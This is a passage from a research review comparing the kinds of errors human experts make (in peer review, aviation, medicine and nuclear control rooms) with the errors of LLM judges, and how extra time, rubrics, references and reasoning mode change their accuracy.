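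Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analyzed which errors 607 reviewers found. On the first paper, the reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors. On all three papers, they most often reported a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. They were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context.

Training helped a little, as the average numbers of major errors found show:

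| Group | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|
| Studied at home | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Attended the training day | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

The differences on the third paper were no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the reviewers' initial scores. The trained reviewers' scores did not fall, so this doesn't mean they had forgotten what they learned. The control group found more errors than before, perhaps through practice or because the third paper was easier.

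On the second paper, the trained reviewers still missed about two thirds of the major errors. Their course covered how to appraise a trial, so it should arguably have helped more if a lack of that knowledge was the main cause. But the course was short, and the 2004 paper cites earlier observational research in which reviewers with long training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on review quality, though the results varied considerably between trials. Reviewers may therefore have missed some of the errors because of gaps in knowledge that a day's teaching does not fill.

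The number of errors in a review may also understate how many the reviewer noticed. Greenhalgh, a professor who had reviewed a paper for one of the *BMJ*'s studies, objected that a busy reviewer stops after listing enough flaws to justify rejecting a bad paper. Richard Smith, the editor of the *BMJ* during the trial, rejected this in a letter to Times Higher Education, relying partly on memory. The 2008 analysis answers the objection better. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had less reason to stop early, yet they reported fewer errors than those who recommended it. Fewer than 40% of them mentioned the biased assignment of patients, compared with over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection. Reviewers therefore probably failed to notice many of the errors they did not report.

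Some flaws take little specialist knowledge to spot. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* describes another experiment, in which 260 readers examined a trial report containing 39 discrepancies (sets of statements that could not all be true) and missed 95% of them. Noticing that two numbers disagree mostly requires comparing them, so a reader can miss the discrepancy despite having all the medical knowledge needed.

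If experts often fail to make checks they could make, a novice with a checklist might do better. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a report of a randomized trial. After an online course, each checked one paper using a tool that broke eight reporting requirements into short questions. They also used the tool to compare the paper's main outcome with the one its authors had registered in advance. Chauvin and colleagues compared the novices' findings with all the comments the journals' reviewers had made on the same papers. Two experienced assessors determined what was actually missing.

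| | Novices with the checklist | Usual peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged incomplete items | 86% | 20% |
| Passed complete items | 61% | 77% |
| Flagged a changed main outcome | 61% | 11% |
| Passed an unchanged main outcome | 77% | 98% |

The comparison favors the novices, because they had nothing else to check. The usual reviewers had to assess the whole paper and may have noticed gaps they didn't think worth mentioning. But every journal in the study endorsed the reporting guideline, and its requirements are not obscure, so the usual reviewers' low score is more likely due to skipped checks than to ignorance of the requirements.

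The novices using the checklist also wrongly flagged 39% of the complete items, because it counted an item as incomplete if any detail was absent. The experienced assessors objected only when a missing detail would obstruct a later review of the evidence. The checklist did not give the novices the experienced assessors' ability to judge which gaps matter.

### What expertise removes and what it leaves

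Across these tasks, expertise helps most when a reviewer needs specific knowledge to see the fault, as the accountants did. Expertise does less to reduce errors that come from not looking or from not using what one knows. These errors can make up a larger share of an expert's misses without becoming more common, because the expert makes fewer errors of other kinds. The recognition errors in the x-ray study fit this pattern, although the trend is not steady across the intermediate groups.

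Novices and experts differ less than the simple account predicts. The text studies suggest that novices also leave much of their knowledge unused, so a novice who misses an error may still have known enough to catch it. Novices probably miss errors both because they lack knowledge and because they don't use what they have, while experts miss them mainly for the second reason.

None of this directly shows that experts rely on strong-but-wrong rules. A radiologist who studies a nodule and dismisses it may be following such a rule, but eye tracking can't identify it. Better evidence would come from experiments that give doctors cases with a misleading resemblance to familiar ones and vary the time allowed for diagnosis.

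### Whether a larger model is a more expert reviewer

Size is the obvious counterpart to expertise in an AI evaluator, because larger models store more knowledge. Calderon and colleagues found in their tests that recall failures make up a larger share of the remaining errors as models get larger. We would expect much the same shift as a person gains expertise. The largest models, like Plumb's students, also did not use some of the knowledge they had.

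Some of this carries over to grading. Krumdick and colleagues' judges did far better on questions they could answer themselves, as accountants did better on accounting errors. But even on those questions, GPT-4o misgraded some answers, and it agreed with human markers less closely without a reference answer than with one written by a person. Knowledge can also cause errors, as when a judge grades by its own correct answer instead of the conflicting reference it was told to use.

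A larger physics grader will almost certainly have learned that a rolling ball has rotational energy. This removes one of the four explanations for its wrong verdict, that it lacks the concept. It may still skip the check, apply the falling-stone formula or write the wrong word.

Subject training, in which developers train an existing model further on material from one field, is a closer match for an accountant's qualification. A developer could adapt Galletta's design to test this by training a copy of a model on accounting texts, then having both versions check the same spreadsheets, some with planted accounting errors and others with planted typing errors. If the training acts like human expertise, the trained copy should catch more of the accounting errors than the original and about the same number of typing errors. Repeating the test with a larger model would separate the effect of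 subject training from that of size.

For evaluators, a rubric can sometimes replace expertise, as the checklist did for Chauvin's novices. Jayarao and colleagues' small judge did much better on safety questions when it had a written rubric. A developer can include the rubric in every prompt, so its effect doesn't wear off as training can. Like the checklist, though, a rubric helps only with the faults its writer thought to include, and a judge that applies it too literally may reject good answers.

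Models differ most clearly from human experts on simple steps. People usually learn these before harder ones, so nobody needs to test whether an accountant who can apply a lease standard can also add up a column of numbers. A model that can do the harder steps may still fail the simple ones. Claude Opus 4 could solve difficult mathematical problems, but in Gema and colleagues' experiment, it became worse at counting a single room the longer it reasoned about a question that resembled a famous paradox. A more capable model is also not always more consistent. On one of Ayyagari's leaderboards, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 changed far fewer of its verdicts between identical runs than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5.

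Slips probably also have different causes in language models than in human experts, since a model does not get bored by its thousandth solution. In Hägele and colleagues' tests, variance made up no smaller a share of larger models' errors on the hardest questions. This was because bias fell faster than variance, which can happen without anything like an expert's wandering attention.

A person's qualifications are also a better guide to how they will do on related tasks than a model's test scores are for the model. A developer who knows that an AI evaluator grades university physics well should still check whether it reads numbers correctly and gives the same verdict when it grades the same answer twice.

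Radiology's three kinds of miss could make that check more informative. A model processes every word of a solution, so it has no exact equivalent of a nodule that the eyes never reach, but its written reasoning gives a rough record of what it considered. The evaluator may never mention the faulty step, may repeat it without objecting, or may identify the fault and then excuse it, as the lenient judges in *RealMath-Eval* did. Researchers could plant the same faults in solutions given to small and large evaluators and count each kind of miss, much as Donovan and Litchfield did with their four groups. The counts would have a similar weakness to the one-second cut-off, because an evaluator may consider a step without writing about it.

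## What extra time does for human reviewers

Extra time gives people a chance to notice an error and work out the right answer. Someone who has written the wrong word can correct it as soon as they see it. Correcting a conclusion based on a false belief is harder, because the person has to find the result odd, doubt the belief and replace it with a better one, which can be impossible without new information.

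### How many of their own errors people notice

Reason gave a chapter of the 1990 book, *The detection of errors*, to how people discover and recover from their errors. SKYbrary's *Human Error Types* (2024), a reference page on aviation safety, lists these figures for the three levels of performance:

| Level | Share of all errors | Noticed by the person who made them | Noticed and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
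| Skill-based | 61% | 86% (range 75–95%) | About 70% |
| Rule-based | 27% | 73% (range 50–90%) | About 50% |
| Knowledge-based | 11% | 70% (range 50–80%) | About 25% |

Correction rates differ much more between the levels than detection rates do. If the last two columns describe the same errors, people corrected about four in five of the skill-based errors they noticed, but only a little over a third of the knowledge-based ones. Skill-based errors are the most common because people do far more routine work than problem-solving, though any single piece of problem-solving is more likely to go wrong.

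SKYbrary does not name the studies behind these numbers. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, traces the 86% to Reason's book, where it is the average of three 1980s studies, by Allwood, by Bagnara and colleagues, and by Rizzo and colleagues. The other detection rates probably come from the same studies. The origin of the correction rates is unclear, so they deserve less weight.

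The studies were small, and their tasks were very different from reviewing someone else's work. Allwood's study had only 16 participants. They caught most of their execution errors but, as Panko reports, none of the steps they had skipped. The average detection rate for skill-based errors can therefore be high even when those errors include lapses that people almost never catch.

Rizzo and colleagues watched 16 people search a database. The searchers made 1,277 errors and noticed 1,097 of them (86%). The difference in how often they missed each type of error depended heavily on the task. In one version, they missed 16% of their slips and lapses, 14% of their rule-based mistakes and 18% of their knowledge-based ones. In the other, they looked for a different item in each session, but always in the same record, and missed 5% of slips and lapses, 6% of rule-based mistakes and 32% of knowledge-based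 ones.

People usually caught slips and lapses suddenly, without an odd result to alert them, but they more often discovered knowledge-based mistakes because a result looked strange. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), in *Prospective issues for error detection*, explain that a slip conflicts with what the person intended, so they can notice it from either the action or its result, whereas a mistake agrees with the plan, so they can notice it only from the result.

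An examiner who means to put a cross but starts to draw a tick may catch the error before finishing the mark. But one who applies the falling-stone formula to the rolling ball gets 5.9 meters per second. Because this matches the student's answer, the examiner could look at it for some time without becoming suspicious.

### Pilots and the errors they never report

Records from real cockpits seem to reverse the laboratory results. Alexander analyzed 245 reports of incidents on commercial passenger flights, which crew members had sent to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System between 1988 and 1996. Two researchers classified each error independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. The table shows who detected the errors at each level:

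| Who detected the error | Skill-based | Rule-based | Knowledge-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot who made it | 31 (19%) | 3 (10%) | 12 (50%) |
| The other crew member | 31 (19%) | 9 (31%) | 5 (21%) |
| Air traffic control | 96 (59%) | 17 (59%) | 6 (25%) |
| Other ground staff | 6 (4%) | 0 | 1 (4%) |

These pilots detected half of their own knowledge-based errors but fewer than one in five of their skill-based ones. Based on Reason's averages, we would expect a higher detection rate for the skill-based errors.

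Much of the difference probably comes from how errors get into the files. Pilots have a strong incentive to report an error once it has led to a violation, because a report can spare them a penalty, but they have little reason to report a wrong setting they corrected a second later. Suppose pilots make 1,000 slips and correct 900 before the aircraft strays from its assigned path. Of the other 100, they find 19 themselves and controllers find 81. If only those 100 were reported, the files would show pilots catching 19% of their slips, when they had caught 91.9%.

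Alexander describes a hospital study that shows how many errors can go unreported. In 1962, Barker had an observer watch nine nurses give medication. The observer recorded 93 errors, and the nurses noticed none of them. Barker estimated that the hospital had about 51,000 such errors a year, while staff had formally reported 36.

Diaries have the opposite bias, because people can't write down errors they never discover. Sellen's *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994) drew on nearly 600 errors from a diary study. In Sellen's earlier report on such diaries, which Alexander summarizes, another person had to step in for only 15.6% of errors. Laboratory studies avoid both biases by recording everything people do, but their tasks are simpler and people can usually work at their own pace.

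Pilots caught more of their knowledge-based errors than of their rule-based ones, although the numbers are small, and selection does not obviously explain the difference. Alexander suggests that pilots following a well-established rule are convinced it is right and don't look for evidence against it, while pilots working something out by trial and error are less sure and keep checking whether it worked. If so, people in unfamiliar situations may make good use of extra time because they already have doubts.

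Many of the pilots' mistakes began with a misunderstood instruction from air traffic control. If a pilot mishears the assigned altitude and flies to the wrong one, every check will seem to confirm that the aircraft is where it should be. The error is knowledge-bound because only someone who knows the real instruction can detect it. Extra time would help only if the pilot used it to ask the controller.

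Lapses were hard to notice without a scheduled check. Pilots who forgot a step later found 22 of the 85 lapses themselves, more than Alexander had expected, but often only after a violation. Routine checks revealed 47% of the lapses that someone on board detected. People who forget to do something have no action or result to observe, so they tend to notice only when a procedure requires them to check.

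### A time curve for each level

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants have tried to quantify the effect of time. The Human Cognitive Reliability model, which Hannaman, Spurgin and Lukic developed in 1984, has a separate curve for each of Rasmussen's levels, showing the probability that a control-room crew has still not responded to an emergency after a given time.

Su, Gao and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure in *Handling Uncertainty in Human Cognitive Reliability Method for Safety Assessment*. The analyst first estimates the median response time, by which half of all crews would have responded, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress, the design of the controls and the operator's experience. The median falls by 15% for a well-trained operator and rises by 40% for a novice. The analyst then decides whether the task is skill-, rule- or knowledge-based and reads the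 probability from a Weibull curve.

If t is the time since the emergency began and T is the adjusted median, the probability that a crew has not yet responded is:

P(t) = exp{−[(t/T − γ)/η]^β}

Here γ sets the earliest possible response as a fraction of the median, η sets how far the responses spread out after that, and β sets the shape of the curve. Before the time γT, no crew has responded and P is 1. With the usual parameter values, the formula gives these results:

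| Level | γ | η | β | No response at the median | At twice the median | At three times the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 0.7 | 0.407 | 1.2 | 50% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| Rule-based | 0.6 | 0.601 | 0.9 | 50% | 11.8% | 3.1% |
| Knowledge-based | 0.5 | 0.791 | 0.8 | 50% | 18.9% | 8.1% |

For example, at twice the median time on the knowledge-based level, (2 − 0.5)/0.791 is 1.90. Raising this to the power 0.8 gives 1.67, and exp(−1.67) is about 0.19. Nearly one crew in five would still be working on the problem, compared with fewer than one in fifty on a skill-based task. The difference in clock time is even larger because unfamiliar problems usually have longer medians.

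These curves measure slow responses, not wrong ones, so they are not recovery rates. In Su and colleagues' worked example, operators have 79 seconds to shut down a reactor by hand after the automatic system fails. The example allows 15 seconds for diagnosis and explicitly leaves out the chance that the diagnosis is wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island did respond, but they had misdiagnosed the plant's condition.

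The results also depend on which level the analyst assigns to a task, such as skill-based or knowledge-based, and this may be hard to judge. Dolby (1990), in *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model*, timed operators on a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The times agreed with the model's basic framework, but its results were very sensitive to the level chosen. If an analyst calls a task knowledge-based instead of skill-based, the formula's estimate of the share of crews that have not responded at twice the median response time rises more than tenfold.

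The levels may not be distinct enough for such a choice. He and Söffker (2023), in *Quantification of human behavior levels by extending Rasmussen's SRK model*, assigned tasks from three databases to the levels and concluded that the error probabilities form a continuum. Su and colleagues let several analysts divide their judgment between levels and then blend the parameters. This avoids choosing a single level but still relies on the analysts' opinions.

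### Doctors who hurry and doctors who take their time

Medical diagnosis offers a more direct test, because researchers can vary how long doctors think and count right and wrong answers. In *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors* (2014), medical education researcher Geoffrey Norman and colleagues, including Sherbino, gave 20 written cases to 204 doctors in their second year of specialist training. They told one group to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and another to be careful, thorough and reflective.

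Doctors in the careful group spent an average of 89 seconds on each case and those in the quick group 69, but the two groups were almost equally accurate, at 45.0% and 44.5%. In both groups, doctors spent about 17 seconds longer on the cases they got wrong. Harder cases probably took more time and also produced more wrong answers, so this difference doesn't show that thinking longer caused the errors.

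The test had two weaknesses. The researchers tested the quick group in 2010 and the careful group in 2011 instead of assigning people to the groups at random. The instruction to be thorough also added only 20 seconds, which may be too little to show the effects of real deliberation.

*Disrupting Diagnostic Reasoning* (2015), by Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, corrected the first weakness by randomly assigning 152 trainee doctors and 46 emergency physicians to fast or slow instructions. The researchers also interrupted them on some cases. The slow group took 73 seconds per case and the fast group 55, again with no difference in accuracy. Interruptions added about eight seconds and did not affect accuracy either. Experience did have a large effect. The emergency physicians were right 71% of the time, compared with 43% for the trainees, and they were also faster.

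A second look at the same case helps only slightly. In another 2015 study, *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors*, Monteiro and colleagues had 47 trainees diagnose 16 cases and then go back to any they wanted to reconsider. The trainees changed 8% of their diagnoses, and their average score rose from 1.20 to 1.22 out of 2. That small net gain may include some right answers that became wrong as well as wrong ones that became right.

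Giving people less time can still do harm. ALQahtani and colleagues reported in 2016 that trainees who believed they were falling behind schedule made more diagnostic errors than trainees under no such pressure. Perhaps doctors need a minimum amount of time to take in a case and gain little from having more. The experiment changed how rushed the trainees felt as well as how long they spent, so stress may also have harmed their reasoning.

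None of these experiments sorted the errors by type. Written cases leave little room for slips of the hand, and an interrupted doctor could reread the page, which may be why interruptions did no harm. The pilots had no page to reread, and interruptions contributed to 20 of their lapses and none of their slips.

### Structured reflection

A doctor who is told only to think carefully can use the extra time on the diagnosis they already have in mind. In structured reflection, the doctor follows set steps. They write down a first diagnosis, then list the findings that support it, the findings that contradict it and the expected findings that are absent. They do the same for alternative diagnoses before deciding.

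Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010) tested this procedure in *Effect of Availability Bias and Reflective Reasoning on Diagnostic Accuracy Among Internal Medicine Residents*. In Rotterdam, 36 trainee doctors first rated how well a given diagnosis fitted each of six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases. The researchers had chosen half of these to look like earlier cases but have a different cause. A trainee who had just seen the earlier case might give the same diagnosis again, an error that psychologists call availability bias. This closely resembles applying a strong-but-wrong rule, except that the rule is strong because of a recent example rather than a long record of success.

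Resemblance to earlier cases misled only the second-year trainees. They scored 1.55 out of 4 on the similar cases and 2.19 on the others, while the first-year trainees did no worse on the similar cases. When the trainees diagnosed the similar cases again using structured reflection, the second-years' average rose to 2.03, and the first-years' rose from 2.03 to 2.31. The second-years therefore regained most of the points they had lost to the misleading resemblance, without learning any new facts about the patients.

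The experiment had no group that took a second look without the procedure, so some of the gain could have come from rereading. But Monteiro's trainees gained almost nothing from an unguided second look, which suggests that the procedure's structure mattered. The comparison is loose, because those trainees chose which cases to revisit and the cases were not designed to mislead them.

Rizzo, Parlangeli and colleagues (1996) argue in *HCI in Italy* that people often fail to use knowledge they have because nothing in the situation activates it, and that new information can call up the knowledge needed to judge it. This is one reason structure might help. A doctor who must list the findings against flu has to look at the child's stiff neck again, which may bring meningitis to mind. Similarly, an examiner who has to write down what in the question speaks against the falling-stone formula has a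 reason to stop at the word "rolls".

The average benefit across studies is modest. *Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy of Cognitive Reasoning Tools for the Workplace Setting* (Staal, Hooftman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 29 controlled experiments, with 2,732 students and professionals, on tools such as checklists and guided reflection. Without the three studies that trained people with the tool beforehand, the tools raised accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations. At that rate, an average doctor using a tool would do about as well as a doctor at the 58th percentile without one.

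An average like this is weak evidence about any one kind of error. If a tool helps doctors who have overlooked a sign but not those who don't know the disease, its average effect will be small wherever that lack of knowledge is common. Mamede's cases were designed to lead doctors into one particular error, so the procedure had more errors to correct than it would in an ordinary set of cases.

### Bias or missing knowledge

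Researchers disagree about which of these problems causes most diagnostic errors. Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, has argued since the early 2000s that many errors come from biases in fast, intuitive thinking, and that doctors should learn to recognize these biases and deliberately slow down. On this view, the doctor usually has the necessary knowledge but fails to apply it.

*Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine*, by Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), supports this view. They reviewed 100 cases of diagnostic error and found that the most common single cause was premature closure, in which a doctor stops considering alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis. Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

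But the reviewers of such cases know how they ended. In *Is Bias in the Eye of the Beholder?* (2017), Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues had doctors look for biases in written cases whose endings implied that the first diagnosis was either right or wrong. The doctors found more biases when the ending implied an error, and they disagreed about which biases were present. Premature closure is especially easy to find in hindsight, because any doctor who settles on a wrong diagnosis has by definition stopped too soon. The written case would look the same if the doctor had never heard of the right disease.

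In a 2017 review, *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, Geoffrey Norman, Monteiro and colleagues concluded that both fast and slow thinking produce errors, that gaps in knowledge are an important cause, and that teaching doctors about biases does little to improve their accuracy. The experiments with fast and slow instructions fit this conclusion, as does the large advantage of the experienced physicians. But experience gives doctors better rules and more practice in telling similar diseases apart, as well as more facts, so their advantage doesn't show that the trainees' errors came mostly from gaps in knowledge.

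A later experiment suggests the two explanations overlap. Mamede and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunising' Physicians Against Availability Bias in Diagnostic Reasoning*, taught trainees which features distinguish diseases that look alike. When the researchers later set the same kind of trap as in Rotterdam, the trainees were less likely to fall for it with the diseases they had studied, even though they had not been taught about bias. A doctor who knows the distinguishing features well has a specific rule that can compete with a misleading first impression, much as the rolling rule has to compete with the falling-stone rule.

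Whether more thinking would correct a biased diagnosis may therefore depend on how much the doctor knows. The Rotterdam trainees could correct their errors because they already had the relevant knowledge. A trainee who had never learned what distinguishes the two diseases would be unable to list any findings against the first diagnosis.

### The kind of help each error needs

Extra time alone seems to help most with slips, if the person can see what they have done and can still undo it. An examiner who ticks the wrong box will probably notice if the marks stay on the desk for another minute, but more time doesn't help once the marks are filed. Most of the evidence comes from people catching their own errors as they worked, so it applies less to reviewers who return to a finished verdict.

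Prompts help reviewers catch lapses more than extra time does. In *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (Allwood and Montgomery, 1982), problem-solvers noticed 25 of their 56 errors unaided, most often because a calculation gave an extreme value. Instructions to check each step in various ways eliminated nine errors. A forgotten step produces no extreme value, so an examiner who has left out a check needs a list that includes it. The cockpit reports support this, since crews most often discovered lapses through routine checks.

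Structured reflection suits a rule-based mistake when the person knows a better rule and something in the case should remind them of it. Telling people to be careful is a poor substitute, judging by the experiments with fast and slow instructions. Reflection should also help with knowledge-based mistakes caused by poor reasoning, although researchers have seldom separated these from mistakes caused by ignorance. It can't do much when the person believes in a bad rule, because they will judge the evidence they list by the same rule.

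When a reviewer lacks a fact, more time or structure probably won't help unless it leads them to look it up or ask. Another person can supply the fact, and can also help when the reviewer has the facts but is stuck. Blavier and colleagues describe a 1984 study by Woods in which operators readily detected their own errors of execution, but needed someone with a fresh view of the problem to detect their errors of diagnosis. The operators had become fixed on one explanation of what was happening. Blavier and colleagues also cite a 1997 study in which outsiders caught errors more easily if they were experts in the field, and caught mistakes more easily than slips.

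## What extra deliberation does for AI evaluators

If longer deliberation corrects some kinds of errors better than others, two evaluators with the same accuracy could improve by very different amounts when given the same number of extra tokens. A short formula makes this prediction precise enough to test experimentally.

### A formula for the gain

Suppose an evaluator grades the same items twice, first with little deliberation and then with more. Its accuracy goes up by the share of verdicts that the extra deliberation corrects and down by the share that it spoils:

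change in accuracy = Σ (eᵢ × rᵢ) − a × h

Here eᵢ is the share of all verdicts that are errors of type i, rᵢ is the recovery rate for that type, a is the share of verdicts that were initially right, and h is the harm rate.

Nobody appears to have measured recovery rates by error type, so the numbers in this example are invented. Evaluators A and B each grade 100 items and get 20 wrong, but they make different kinds of errors:

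| Type of error | Recovery rate | A's errors | A's errors corrected | B's errors | B's errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 0.7 | 5 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Lapse | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rule-based mistake | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Reasoning-bound error | 0.6 | 4 | 2.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Knowledge-bound error | 0.05 | 3 | 0.15 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Total | | 20 | 8.55 | 20 | 3.4 |

With a harm rate of 0.02, the extra deliberation also makes 1.6 of the 80 right verdicts wrong. Evaluator A therefore gains about 7 points and Evaluator B about 2.

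Small changes in the harm rate matter because right verdicts usually far outnumber wrong ones. Evaluator B would gain nothing at a harm rate of 4.3%, and Evaluator A would gain nothing at 10.7%. An evaluator that starts at 96% accuracy has less room to improve. Correcting half of its errors would add 2 points, and a harm rate of 2.1% would cancel that gain.

Most experiments report only accuracy before and after deliberation. These figures are not enough to work out how often deliberation corrects wrong verdicts and how often it spoils right ones, but they do limit what both rates can be. If accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, deliberation must have spoiled at least a tenth of the right verdicts. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, deliberation must have corrected at least half of the errors.

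A record of every verdict would give both rates, but chance would inflate them. If a judge has an 80% chance of being right on each of 100 items and is run twice with no change, the second run will, on average, correct 16 of the first run's 20 errors and spoil 16 of its 80 right verdicts. The recovery rate would then appear to be 80% and the harm rate 20%. A researcher measuring the effect of deliberation therefore needs a second quick run for comparison.

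### Judges without a reference answer

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters as judges on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. Each judge saw a question and two answers and chose the better one without a reference answer. Even with reasoning mode off, the judge wrote a short explanation before its verdict, so the experiment compares brief and long deliberation.

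Mathematics and coding had an advantage over safety and knowledge questions on all three benchmarks. The formula predicts this pattern if errors in mathematics come mostly from limits in reasoning and errors on knowledge questions come mostly from limits in knowledge.

A small gain in accuracy can also mean that the judge had few errors to correct. Zhang and colleagues read individual cases and found that judges usually gave the same verdict with and without reasoning on questions of factual recall. Matching verdicts leave accuracy almost unchanged, whether both are wrong, perhaps because the judge lacked the fact, or both are right and there was nothing to correct.

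In the case analysis, reasoning also sometimes led a judge to widen the scope of its evaluation, bring in irrelevant considerations and reach a worse verdict. Another experiment suggests that some of this harm is predictable. The researchers trained a small neural network, called a router, to read each item and decide whether the judge should reason about it. On new items similar to its training data, the router often matched or beat a judge that always reasoned, at about half the cost. It could beat that judge only if reasoning made some verdicts worse and the items contained signs of where that was likely.

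Zhang and colleagues prompted the judge, Qwen3-4B, to decide whether each item needed reasoning. It chose reasoning for nearly all of them, so its decisions did not help identify which items needed it.

Jayarao and colleagues also switched reasoning on and off in small Qwen3 models, and they compared reasoning with other remedies. The quick judge could get a rubric, seven graded examples, a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or three tries at each verdict. Their published accuracies for Qwen3-4B on RewardBench imply that each remedy removed the following share of the quick judge's errors, after subtracting any new errors it caused:

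| Remedy | Hard chat questions | Safety | Mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quick verdicts combined | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Seven graded examples | 23% | 47% | 9% |
| Rubric | 22% | 71% | 6% |
| Reference answer from another model | 26% | 37% | 37% |
| Reasoning mode | 47% | 22% | 83% |

These differences are good evidence that the errors were of different kinds. In mathematics and coding, reasoning removed most of the errors and the rubric almost none, while on safety questions the rubric removed more than three times as many errors as reasoning. The graded examples also helped most on safety questions, probably because they, like the rubric, contain some information about the developer's policy.

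However, the remedies do not isolate one kind of error. A reference answer on a safety question shows the judge how a stronger model handles the request, so the judge can learn a standard from it as well as a fact. The two studies are also not fully independent, because both used Qwen3 models and RewardBench.

### Judges with a reference answer

Laddha and colleagues, whose judges had the reference answer, got different results in mathematics. For both the 10-token and the 8,192-token verdicts, they told the judge to grade only the final answer and ignore the student's working, but for the longer verdict they also asked for an explanation first.

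Two of the test sets show how much the results varied. GSM-Plus consists of school mathematics problems that its creators altered to make them harder to solve by habit. In WinoGrande, the solver has to decide which of two people or things a sentence refers to. The last column gives the lowest recovery or harm rate that could have produced each change:

| Judge and test set | 10 tokens | 8,192 tokens | Implied minimum |
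|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM-Plus | 96.0% | 85.5% | Harm rate of 10.9% |
| Phi-4, GSM-Plus | 97.0% | 90.3% | Harm rate of 6.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM-Plus | 97.7% | 91.6% | Harm rate of 6.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, WinoGrande | 71.4% | 94.6% | Recovery rate of 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WinoGrande | 64.4% | 85.4% | Recovery rate of 59% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, WinoGrande | 91.6% | 75.5% | Harm rate of 17.5% |

Much of the harm in mathematics was to judges that had little room to improve. Of the 13 judges that Laddha and colleagues tested at both token limits, eight scored above 93% on GSM-Plus with a quick verdict, and seven of those got worse with more tokens. The other five scored below 90%, and all improved. A judge that starts at 97% can gain at most 3 points, while even a modest harm rate lowers its score by more than that.

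The harm rates still need explaining, since all are well above the 2% in the invented example. Laddha and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B's new errors were concentrated on solutions that were partly right but had a wrong final answer. As the judge reasoned, it followed the student's plausible steps and neglected the simple comparison it had to make. The student models got about 30% of the GSM-Plus problems wrong. If the judge's whole loss of accuracy came from those wrong solutions, it newly accepted about a third of them.

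This looks like a rule-based mistake that deliberation caused. The judge seems to have accepted solutions because their steps made sense, even though it had the right answer and an instruction to ignore the steps. The quick judge mostly followed the prompt.

Deliberation can also make a judge more sensitive to instructions about its attitude. When Laddha and colleagues told Phi-4-mini to act as a highly critical academic reviewer, its accuracy over all the test sets fell from 88.2% to 86.9% with quick verdicts and from 87.6% to 75.7% with long ones. They suggest that a longer chain of reasoning gives the instruction more chances to affect the verdict. But an instruction to be lenient lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy by 10.2 points with quick verdicts and only 2.4 with long ones.

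Debate, another way to add deliberation, also did some harm. In one test, three copies of Qwen3-4B read each other's verdicts and revised their own for up to five rounds. Their accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for a single copy with the same token limit. In 35–40% of the cases where the copies disagreed at first, a copy that had been right changed its verdict in response to the others' wrong arguments.

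### Whether the reference answer explains the clash

The obvious explanation for the disagreement about mathematics is the reference answer, which reduces much of the grading to matching two numbers.

The studies by Jayarao and colleagues and Laddha and colleagues have three models in common, which makes it possible to compare the same judge with and without a reference. MATH is a set of competition problems. Each cell gives accuracy with quick verdicts and then with reasoning:

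| Judge | No reference, mathematics and coding pairs | With reference, MATH | With reference, GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.5% to 70.3% | 65.5% to 81.1% | 72.1% to 84.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.8% to 86.9% | 83.7% to 90.3% | 88.5% to 88.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.1% to 96.1% | 93.8% to 92.7% | 97.7% to 91.6% |

Reasoning raised every model's accuracy by 19 to 21 points when there was no reference. With a reference, reasoning still helped the smallest model a good deal, helped Qwen3-1.7B less, and lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy. We would expect this if the reference removes the errors that reasoning would otherwise correct. The smallest model may still make errors when matching answers to the reference, which would leave more for reasoning to correct.

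The comparison is rough because the tasks differ in other ways. A judge choosing between two answers can get 50% right by guessing, and more than two thirds of the RewardBench pairs in the first column test coding. But another result from Jayarao and colleagues also suggests that a reference answer can partly replace reasoning. In mathematics and coding, Claude's reference answer alone improved the quick Qwen3-4B judge almost half as much as reasoning did.

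The reference cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Laddha and colleagues supplied one for every subject. The quick Qwen3-4B judge got more than a quarter of its WinoGrande verdicts wrong, even though it only had to compare two answer labels, which should be even easier than comparing two numbers.

Laddha and colleagues attribute the gain on WinoGrande to the need for step-by-step work to decide what a pronoun refers to, but only the student needs to do that work, because the judge already has the right answer. Missing knowledge is also an unlikely cause, because the smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 85.9% with quick verdicts and Qwen3-4B only 71.4%. The quick judge may have graded by its own view of the sentence instead of the reference, as judges did when researchers swapped in false references. If so, longer reasoning may have brought it back to its instructions. The format may also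 have caused trouble, because WinoGrande numbers its options 1 and 2 and the scoring program converted these to A and B. If the judge saw a number in one place and a letter in the other, it had to make the conversion itself.

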